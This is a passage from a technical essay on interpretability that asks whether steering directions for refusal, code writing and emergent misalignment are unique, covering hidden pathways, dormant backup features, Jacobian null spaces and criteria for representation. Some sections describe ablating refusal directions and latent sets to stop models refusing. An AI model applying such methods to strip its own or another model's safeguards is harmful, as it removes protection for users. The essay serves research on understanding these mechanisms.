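Gradient searches readily used these pathways. On the pronoun task, when the search could use pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. Measuring how far an intervention moved an activation from its nearest natural neighbors didn't help identify these cases. On that task, interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

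A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limit each later neuron to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The test identified hidden pathways well when individual neurons left their natural range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

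In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where the search had to avoid both the genuine direction and the directions along which activations vary most. Searches for additional refusal or code vectors also exclude directions already found, so the vectors they find may be more likely than a difference in means to rely on neurons outside their natural range.

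### Backup features

A dormant route isn't necessarily artificial. When a researcher removes one component of a network, another sometimes takes over its function. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report something similar for refusal. They searched for sets of sparse autoencoder latents that could be ablated together to stop a model from refusing. Across prompts, the search selected 2,538 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter.

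Ablating an inactive latent has no effect unless that latent switches on once others are gone. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active latents, Llama stopped refusing on 372 of the 861 prompts instead of about 600, and Gemma on 103 instead of about 280. Ablating equal numbers of random active latents had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that refusal has redundant features that stay dormant until others are suppressed.

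In Llama, the redundant latents may be responding to the disturbance from the ablation rather than acting as a backup mechanism. About 74% of them became active on formatting tokens after the ablation, nearly all of them on the marker that begins the text. A transformer's first token receives no information from later ones, so its activation can't reflect whether the request is harmful. Many of these latents are also described as relating to punctuation or programming. In Gemma, the redundant latents became active on a wider range of tokens, which fits a backup mechanism better.

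Prakash and colleagues also forced the redundant latents to be active on harmless requests. Moderate activation values led Gemma to describe meditation as harmful, and larger values made it refuse to discuss the topic. Llama only repeated the word "no". This shows that the redundant latents can push Gemma toward refusal, but they could do so through the same later components as the latents they replace.

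Ablating a direction at every layer also removes anything a backup component writes along it. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction largely stops refusal in many models. In those models, any strong backup components probably also write along that direction, or depend on something that does. Several components could then back one another up while contributing to the same signal.

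### Telling the cases apart

Distinct directions could be different inputs to one mechanism, parts of parallel mechanisms that the model normally uses, or inputs to artificial routes. The following tests, in which A is an established direction and B is a new one, would help separate these cases.

| Test | One mechanism | Parallel mechanisms | B uses an artificial route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let only A's circuit carry B's effect | B still works | B mostly fails | B mostly fails |
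| Block A's circuit while steering with B | B mostly fails | B still works | B still works |
| Keep later activity within its natural range | B still works | B still works | B mostly fails |
| Look for activity in B's circuit on ordinary prompts that call for the behavior | Active | Active on at least some prompts | Silent |

No single row is decisive. Backup mechanisms make the last row harder to interpret, since a backup may be inactive until something else fails. Parallel mechanisms may also share their last few edges, because they have to produce the same words.

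For refusal, the evidence favors the view that many directions feed into one mechanism. Cheng and colleagues' exchanges are a version of the first test, and their results are hard to explain if each vector has its own route. The results don't rule out an artificial route that all three vectors share, because the researchers didn't compare the steering circuits with a circuit for ordinary refusals. But such a route seems unlikely to explain everything. In some of their tests, the model refused harmful requests without steering and complied when they subtracted a vector. Ablating a difference-in-means direction also interferes with refusals that steering didn't induce.

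This conclusion applies to partly overlapping vectors added at the same layer. Nobody seems to have swapped circuits between orthogonal directions from a refusal cone, or between the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues selected for representational independence. Those directions are the best candidates for parallel mechanisms, but they are also the most likely to act through an artificial route found by the search.

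Emergent misalignment has no comparable test yet. The nearest is an experiment by Haseeb and Tahir, who took three attention heads that were influential in all three of their fine-tuned models and copied the heads' outputs from one model into another. The copied outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on which of two fixed answers the model favored, which suggests that the heads do similar work in all three models. But the experiment compares fine-tuned models, using answers that the model trained on medical advice had written, and it doesn't show whether different steering vectors in one model share a circuit. Dunefsky's four misalignment vectors would be a natural place to test this, since all four act in the same model and the cosines between them fall in much the same range as those between Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors.

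## Can behavior alone ever single out one direction?

Tracing a circuit requires access to every layer between the steering vector and the output. In most steering studies, a researcher just adds a vector and checks what the model writes. This test can single out one direction only if no other vector would produce the same result.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use the term for models whose true parameters a researcher could estimate to any precision with enough data and computing power. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. They conclude that steering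 vectors aren't identifiable without further constraints, so successful steering can't show which direction represents a trait.

### Changes that leave the output alone

When the strength α is small, adding αv to the activation changes the model's logits on a prompt x by approximately

αJ(x)v

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d dimensions of the residual stream. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v₀ is in the null space of J(x), and

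J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. If J(x) has rank r, its null space has d − r dimensions, and infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v whenever r is less than d.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, the model has two logits, and J has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying J by n = (1, 1, −1) gives (0, 0), so we can add any multiple of n to a steering vector without changing the logits.

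| Steering vector | Cosine with (2, 0, 0) | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| (3, 1, −1) | 0.90 | (2, 0) |
| (4/3, −2/3, 2/3) | 0.82 | (2, 0) |
| (0, −2, 2) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (−2, −4, 4) | −0.33 | (2, 0) |

Vectors that are orthogonal, or that point partly in opposite directions, can therefore have identical effects. Each vector in the table is (4/3, −2/3, 2/3) plus a multiple of n. We can call (4/3, −2/3, 2/3) their effective part because it is what remains after we remove their null-space components.

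The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of J's null space. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J could have rank d and no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank, the number of singular values that aren't negligible, is much lower in practice.

### How large is the null space?

The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying by n gives (1, 0), so a change that had no effect on the first prompt affects the second. Only the zero vector is null for both prompts, so the outputs on the two together would determine v exactly.

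Venkatesh and Kurapath recognize that a vector must be null for every prompt, but they argue that adding prompts doesn't help because all prompts depend on the same small set of dimensions. As evidence, they estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and at least 86% in Qwen 2.5 3B, have no effect on the output. To get this estimate, they recorded activations on 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, and counted the singular values above 0.01. There were 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, depending on the layer.

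This method can't support the conclusion. The covariance of 200 activations can't have a rank above 200, so the method would classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as null regardless of how the models work. The published percentages are lower only because they don't follow from the paper's formula. For a rank of 57 out of 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 98.6%, not 94.3%. All six published figures match dividing the rank by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

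The covariance measures how activations vary, and the Jacobian measures how later layers respond to changes in them, so the two can have different null spaces. In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, one hidden number is always zero but would change the output if altered. The covariance method would count that number's axis as null. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two null spaces coincide.

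Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and multiplied them together. Their measure of effective rank, which depends on how evenly the squared singular values are spread, was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for the whole stack, so a few directions dominate what passes from the bottom of the model to the top.

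But a low effective rank doesn't imply a null space. A map that multiplied seven directions by 1,000 and left the other 4,089 at their original length would have an effective rank of about 7, even though it would send no direction to zero. Fernando and Guitchounts also averaged the Jacobians over prompts before multiplying them, so effects with opposite signs on different prompts could cancel. They gave the model only one token of context and kept at most 512 singular values.

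A better object for this question is the average of JᵀJ over many prompts. For any vector v,

vᵀ E[JᵀJ] v = E[‖Jv‖²]

which is zero only if v is null on essentially every prompt. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimate that this matrix has an effective rank of about 1,990 at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, out of 2,304 dimensions. The rank can't be lower than the effective rank, so the shared null space would have at most about 314 dimensions.

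However, this estimate is indirect. Sarkar and Deka counted the latents that noticeably affected the output in sparse autoencoders of increasing size, then extrapolated from four data points. Their 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well beyond the number of dimensions the model has, and another summary of their data gives about 280, so the size of the shared null space is still unknown.

### Do different vectors really have the same effect?

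Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on behavior, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random orthogonal vector to it, and used classifiers to score the steered text. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and considered them equivalent if the absolute value of d was below 0.2.

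Averaged over ten random vectors, the absolute value of d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models. With 100 independent test prompts per condition, chance alone would produce about 0.11, so adding the random vectors seems to have made little difference. But the random vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has length 10, adding an orthogonal vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.995, and we would expect two such similar vectors to produce similar scores.

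Some other results are less favorable. With 50 random orthogonal vectors, the average absolute value of d was above 0.2 in three of the ten trait-model combinations. In a test on several kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but more variable scores would make d smaller for the same difference in averages.

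They matched the lengths in only one test, which measured how far the next-token logits moved. These are four of its ten results:

| Model and trait | Steering with v | Adding an orthogonal vector to v | Replacing v with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 144.28 |

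A null vector wouldn't move the logits. In Qwen, the orthogonal vectors moved them 85 to 105% as far as steering did, and in Llama, 54 to 84% as far. Some of this movement may not matter, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Still, the test doesn't support the claim that orthogonal vectors are mostly null.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding an orthogonal vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector. The first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as large in Llama. But the two interventions move the activation by different distances. If all the vectors have length a, adding the orthogonal vector moves the activation by a, while replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2·a, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to v. If the logits respond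 in proportion to distance, the ratio should be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is within Qwen's range but above Llama's.

The lower ratios in Llama have a similar explanation. Replacing v removes its effect and adds that of a random vector. If these two changes are roughly orthogonal, their combined size for formality should be √(119.12² + 64.36²) ≈ 135, close to the measured value of 137. The ratio is lower because v changes Llama's logits more than a random vector does, not because orthogonal vectors are special.

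For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference-in-means vector with the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, yet d was only 0.19. The absolute value of d was at most 0.26 for all ten pairs of vectors.

But the sign of a first principal component such as v₂ is arbitrary, and to first order v₂ and −v₂ have opposite effects. If these vectors strongly affected the traits, about half of them should have pushed in the wrong direction and produced a large d. That didn't happen in any of the ten pairs, and the paper doesn't mention choosing the signs to match the behavior. More likely, neither vector changed the scores much.

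The size of the logit changes also suggests that some of the steering was weak. Qwen has about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a distance of 43.73 corresponds to a typical change of only 0.11 per logit, although a few tokens may have changed much more. The reported values of d compare one steered model with another, not with the unsteered model. If steering with one vector changed a score by only 0.2 standard deviations, a vector that did nothing would nearly count as equivalent to it.

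### One score can't determine a vector

Orthogonal vectors may also leave a trait score unchanged for a simpler reason. The score is a single number, so its Jacobian on one prompt has a single row, the readout direction w for that trait. That row has a null space of d − 1 dimensions, even if the Jacobian of the full set of logits has no null space.

A random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with w, or 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to v would therefore barely change the trait score, though it might change many other things about the text. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a similar explanation, comparing the effect of steering to a steady wind and that of the added vector to turbulence. This explanation doesn't require a large null space for the logits.

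Whether behavior can single out one direction depends on which behavior we measure. One trait score on one prompt can't identify exactly which vector someone added, but the complete outputs on enough prompts could in principle. They still wouldn't show that a trait has only one direction. Even if every vector had a distinct effect on the logits, hundreds of them could still make a model write code, each producing slightly different code.

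### Shallow and deep non-uniqueness

Null-space non-uniqueness is shallow because the equivalent vectors differ only in parts that have no effect on the model's output, so they share the same effective part. Non-uniqueness is deeper if two vectors have different effective parts and still produce the same behavior.

The original J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector (2, 0, 0) changes the logits by (2, 0), and (0, 2, 0) changes them by (0, 2), so each raises a different logit. If the model refuses whenever either logit rises by 2, both vectors cause refusal. Their effective parts, (4/3, −2/3, 2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3, 2/3), have a cosine of −0.5.

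Averaging can distinguish the two cases. The average of any two vectors in the earlier table changes the logits by (2, 0), because averaging keeps the effective part they share. The average of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) changes the logits by only (1, 1), so the model doesn't refuse.

By this test, the non-uniqueness of Jacob G-W's code vectors isn't shallow, at least to first order, because their plain averages failed to produce code. The 800 vectors are also orthogonal, so Bessel's inequality limits how much of a common effective part each could contain. The non-uniqueness of refusal cones would be shallow if a single readout explains them, and deep if parallel mechanisms do. The rank-1 adapter vector for emergent misalignment seems to fall in between, since its effects in later layers only partly match those of the difference-in-means direction.

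For one score on one prompt, non-uniqueness is always shallow at small steering strengths, because every vector that raises the score has a component along w. Deep non-uniqueness can appear only with several outputs, prompts with different readouts, or changes large enough for nonlinearity to matter.

### Choosing the shortest or sparsest vector

An extra requirement can select one vector from a set of equivalent vectors. The simplest requirement is to choose the shortest vector, which is the effective part alone, since any null component only adds length. This resembles the efficiency comparison between general and narrow misalignment.

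However, the shortest vector depends on how we measure length. If a change in the first number counts ten times as much as a change in the others, the shortest vector in the example is about (0.04, −1.96, 1.96), whose cosine with the original choice is 0.59. Yao and colleagues point out that steering vectors and readout directions transform differently when the coordinates change. If each activation h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw. A change of coordinates doesn't affect which vectors are equivalent, but it can change which of them is shortest.

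A model's predictions don't determine the right coordinates either. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider the final step, where the probability of a word depends on λᵀγ, the inner product of the final activation λ and the word's output vector γ. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability the same but changes the angles between vectors. Roeder and colleagues prove that a large family of models is identifiable only up to a linear map. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses a result of this kind to explain why concepts appear as directions.

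The training process may still favor ordinary lengths and angles. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can lead a model to represent independent concepts almost orthogonally, even though the training objective doesn't require it. That would be a reason to prefer the shortest vector, but one based on training rather than behavior.

Another option is to measure distance by how much the model's output changes. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts with a probe, a linear classifier for a concept. Among all final activations that give the probe a chosen value, the method selects the one that changes the model's output distribution least. This reduces side effects, but it can't distinguish vectors that produce identical outputs, and it requires already having the right probe. The required change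 also depends on the starting activation, so the method doesn't yield one fixed steering vector.

Choosing the sparsest vector gives yet another answer. In the example, that vector is (2, 0, 0), the only equivalent vector with a single nonzero entry, but not the shortest. Researchers usually look for sparsity in a learned dictionary of features. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, and proves that a sparse model of the differences can recover the individual concept changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this guarantee as recovery up to order and scale, and raises the question of whether its assumptions hold in deployed models.

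Sparse methods may also replace one direction with several. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on differences between paired activations. They found that a difference-in-means vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusal, and that removing those components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. They don't claim that the component directions are linearly independent.

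### Using other concepts as constraints

We can also require a steering vector to leave other concepts unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch consider concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its gender. A steering vector for gender should change the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". Each requirement that some odds stay fixed is one linear equation, so d − 1 independent requirements leave a single direction.

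This can single out one direction, but only with a great many concepts. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts. Even if all 27 could vary independently, 26 requirements would still leave a space of at least 4,070 dimensions for the remaining concept.

Their causal inner product avoids this problem by adding an assumption. It is a way of measuring angles that makes freely varying concepts orthogonal. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated, and derive the steering direction

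λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

where γ_W is the average difference between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Adding the gender direction in Llama 2 made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't affect the choice between "King" and "king".

The assumption leaves d free numbers in the inner product, and Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing them. For a full set of d freely varying concepts, these numbers affect only the length of each steering vector, not its direction. More seriously, the method applies only to the final layer and to concepts expressible as pairs of single words. Researchers usually steer refusal and misalignment in earlier layers, and neither is easy to express as word pairs.

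*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also questions the evidence for this geometry. Multiplying by the inverse covariance makes most vectors nearly orthogonal, including those for joy and sadness, for categories of random objects, and for concepts in a model with untrained output vectors. The steering results don't depend on this orthogonality.

### Does identifying a concept make steering selective?

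Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several methods on Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse autoencoder latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

Supervised probes identified the concepts better than any of the sparse autoencoders unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods, as the theory predicts. Yet adding the direction of the latent that best matched a concept often changed other concepts too. Finding a latent that tracks one concept in ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee a direction that controls only that concept.

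## What must a direction do to count as a trait's representation?

Tracking a concept is different from controlling it, but calling a direction a trait's "representation" usually implies both. Non-uniqueness leads to a short argument against basing that label on control:

1. Researchers call a direction a trait's representation because it controls the trait.
2. Several distinct directions control the trait equally well.
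3. A trait has only one representation.
4. So controlling a trait doesn't show that a direction is its representation.

If several directions control a trait and at most one represents it, the others control it without representing it. This argument is valid, but each premise is open to doubt.

### Is control the only evidence?

Researchers often have more than control to go on. A difference-in-means direction, for example, also reflects a real difference between two sets of activations.

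Still, researchers often word their results more strongly than the evidence allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals. About half were worded in ways that could imply more than the method showed. They judged this partly by verbs, so loose use of "encodes" would count, which makes the figure better evidence of how researchers write than of how often they are wrong.

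### Do different directions work equally well?

Many of the alternative directions are less effective than the original one. Jacob G-W's later code vectors had to be nearly three times as long as the first. The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues selected for independence had much less effect than the difference-in-means direction. But their single optimized directions removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction and had smaller side effects.

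Braun's vectors are better evidence for the premise. They came from different types of prompt but worked about equally well on average. Their success was also correlated across 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality, so a behavior that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. However, two vectors with the same average success rate may succeed on different prompts.

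Even if one direction clearly had the largest effect on behavior, it wouldn't necessarily be the trait's representation. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1, 0), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and later layers respond to the sum of the two numbers. Moving one unit along the diagonal raises the sum by 1.41, compared with 1 along the first axis, yet the two kinds of request differ only along the first axis. Ranking directions by their effect favors those that later layers are sensitive to, which may not be the ones earlier layers use to encode the trait.

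### Must a trait have only one representation?

A network could store the same information twice. Representing a trait may also take more than one dimension, in which case no single direction could represent all of it.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature really has several dimensions. It treats a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that either are statistically independent or form a mixture, which means roughly that one group is inactive on some inputs. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate features for breeds of dog would form a mixture. A feature that no rotation and shift can split this way is irreducible.

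Their best-known examples are days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles. To test whether models use these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

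On such a circle, a change such as "one day later" has no fixed direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is rotated 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees from the one before. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. A researcher who computed steering vectors from different pairs of days would find several very different directions, though the model represents all the days on one circle.

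Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because other subspaces might act as backups and interfere with the test. Their result therefore shows that changing the circle is enough to change the answer, but the model may also represent the day elsewhere.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute whether the circle is continuous. When they moved activations around it at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbors, but Gupta and colleagues found shifts of similar size from phrases such as "very rainy". Moving an activation up to halfway toward the next day along the circle changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving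 it just as far along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

This weakens the case for an irreducible feature, because a continuous circle is harder to split than seven separate points. It doesn't mean that a single direction represents weekdays, though, since the seven states still take up at least two dimensions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently.

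Refusal cones might also be multi-dimensional features, but the cone searches can't show this. The searches select directions by their effect on the output, while the definition of a multi-dimensional feature concerns how ordinary activations are distributed. Engels and colleagues note the opposite limitation in their definition, which is purely statistical and involves no interventions.

So it is doubtful that a trait has only one representation, but the argument doesn't depend on that premise. A single direction that controls a trait without representing it is enough to show that control is insufficient for representation. Interventions that worked through the hidden pathways Liu and Chen planted provide such cases.

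### Four meanings of "represents"

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what a researcher means by "represents":

| Claim about a direction | Test | What it means if other directions also work |
|---|---|---|
| It is a handle for controlling the trait | Add or ablate it on new prompts | No problem, since a trait can have many handles |
| It carries information about the trait | Try to predict the trait on new prompts from the component along it | No problem, since several directions can carry the same information |
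| The model's own computation uses it | Remove that information from ordinary activations, leave the rest intact, and see whether behavior changes as expected | The claim may still be true, but control is poor evidence for it |
| It stands for the trait as one unified thing | Check that it works across tasks and kinds of prompt, and that other working directions act through it | The claim is in doubt unless the others do act through it |

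A direction can pass one test and fail another. For example, a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means may work well for steering refusal but, at the layer and token where researchers computed that difference, carry little information about which requests are harmful.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish a handle, which can be used to change a model's behavior, from a causal variable, which the model itself uses to produce that behavior. Successful steering with a vector v shows only that v is a handle, since v might mix several concepts or work through a shortcut. To call v the model's variable for honesty, a researcher would also have to show that the model's own computation of honest answers passes through v. The evidence would be better if interventions on v worked on new kinds of text, had specific effects, and combined properly with the model's other computations.

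Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a further requirement, which means ruling out other routes within some stated class. Experiments that find a second refusal direction show that the first is not unique among directions in the residual stream.

They also argue that necessity is hard to establish, because it concerns what would have happened on the same prompt without the component. This seems too pessimistic for language models. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated, which is impossible with a patient who has already taken a drug. It is harder to decide what to put in the component's place, since setting it to zero can itself disturb the model.

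### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives more precise tests for the claims about information and use. Harding considers a model doing a task and asks whether its activations at some point represent a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular. There are three criteria:

- **Information:** a classifier, or probe, can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
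- **Use:** removing this information while preserving information about other properties makes the model worse at the task, in a way that fits the property.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, and correcting them improves the model's output.

Harding's test for use already allows for more than one direction to represent a property. A successful probe shows one way to read the property, but later layers may read it differently. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every successful and plausible probe less certain. In practice, Harding suggests training many probes and treating them as a sample of these. If ablating one direction doesn't stop a model from refusing, the model may still be using information about harm that other directions carry.

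On this account, the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs represents the property, and a single direction is at most one way of reading that pattern. Finding several directions for harmfulness is therefore compatible with the claim that a model represents it, but it is a reason not to treat the first direction found as the representation itself.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model errs because it takes "waltzes" for a verb, changing only that information should make it accept the sentence. A similar test for harmfulness would take harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, set their component along the proposed direction to its usual value for harmless requests, and check whether the model answers. The model should also keep refusing harmful requests when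 their component has its usual value for harmful requests. Otherwise, the intervention may just be suppressing refusal in general.

Refusal fits these criteria less well because it is something the model does, not a property of the request. A refusal direction might work like an instruction to decline, which can't be inaccurate in the way a description can. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) limits its account to states that describe something. This is a reason to distinguish Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction from their refusal direction, and to expect different evidence for each.

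Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, this use enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. He argues that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. For example, a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right, while someone who reads an accurate map upside down will get lost.

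These examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success, but a theory of representation still has to explain what would count as an error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as a version of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a direction is active on harmful requests and also on harmless ones that mention violence. It might represent harm and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "harmful or violent-sounding" and always be right. Both descriptions fit the activations, and adding the direction and observing a refusal doesn't show which is correct. The problem would therefore remain even if only one direction controlled refusal.

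Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A representation should explain behavior across many tasks, just as a map of Toronto should help someone travel between any two points in the city. This requirement is close to the claim that a direction stands for a trait as one unified thing. Current refusal directions have difficulty meeting the requirement, because many of the single-category directions that Joad and colleagues found could induce refusal when added but removed few refusals when ablated.

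### A cone, a subspace or a later variable

If no single direction meets these standards, one proposal is that a subspace represents the trait and the directions researchers find are different lines within it. Engels and colleagues' weekday experiments are the clearest evidence for this kind of representation. For refusal, the main evidence is that directions sampled throughout a concept cone can control the behavior. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying its individual components.

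Treating a subspace, rather than a single direction, as the trait's representation doesn't automatically make that representation unique. If ablating a subspace removes a behavior, ablating a larger subspace that contains it will usually remove the behavior too, up to the whole residual stream. The proposal therefore needs a rule, such as choosing the smallest subspace that works, though two different subspaces could still tie for smallest.

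Another proposal is that the representation is one variable later in the model, perhaps a single number such as the component along a readout direction. The different early directions would have a common effect because they all feed into this variable, but they wouldn't themselves be the representation. The overlap between steering circuits for refusal supports this, as do the similar activations that Jacob G-W's code vectors produce by layer 16.

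All routes to refusal must eventually converge, because they produce similar words, so a variable close to the output may represent only the next token. The choice of layer also affected the results of Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments. Steering around the circle near the output changed the model's predictions smoothly, but steering at an early layer changed them in seven distinct steps. They attribute the smooth change to late activations mapping almost directly onto the output. A good candidate for a refusal variable would lie after the different directions converge but before the wording is determined, and it should have the same effect on refusals with different wording.

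### Directions that change with the input

A trait might also have a single representation but need a different steering direction on each prompt. For example, when a model represents weekdays on a circle, the direction that moves one day later depends on the starting day. A fixed steering vector for such a trait would be an average of many local directions.

Braun's thesis provides a way to check how good an average is. For many questions in each of the 36 datasets, Braun took the difference in activations between an answer that showed the behavior and one that didn't. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

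If all the differences have length 1 and there are many examples, their average cosine with the steering vector is about √c, where c is the average pairwise cosine and measures how well the differences agree. The result is 0.9 when c = 0.81 but only 0.3 when c = 0.09, so in the second case the steering vector is a poor description of any one example.

Agreement among the differences from one type of prompt isn't evidence that a trait has only one direction. The differences may agree partly because the prompts share a format, and Braun's other prompt types gave different vectors. Disagreement could come from a curved representation or from irrelevant differences between the examples.

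Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method that lets the direction vary. They use a nonlinear map φ, based on polynomials of degree 2 or 3, to send each activation h to a new space. There they add a fixed direction z and then map the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The term in brackets restores whatever the map discards. φ has no exact inverse, so the method uses an approximate one. Although z is the same for every prompt, the change in h depends on its initial value.

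Curveball steering did better than linear steering in 10 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight traits in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. It did worse in 5 and the same in 1. It won seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, but only three of the eight on open-ended traits such as humor. In Phi, linear steering changed the multiple-choice answers by at most 2.9 percentage points, so some of the multiple-choice wins are against a weak baseline.

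Raval and colleagues also present more direct evidence of curvature. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few numbers, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence against linearity. But the ratio can't distinguish curvature from a change of scale. If the decoder tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even in a flat space.

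The other evidence for curved representations is that different clusters of activations have different steering directions. Some of this variation would appear even if the trait had one fixed direction. The starting activations in a cluster also have other features in common, and part of these remains in the difference unless the paired activations share them fully. The results show that a nonlinear intervention can steer better on some tasks, but they are weak evidence that the traits have curved representations.

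Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep a fixed direction for each concept but let the best steering vector vary. For one prompt, let v be the difference between a representation that expresses the target concept and the original one. They assume that

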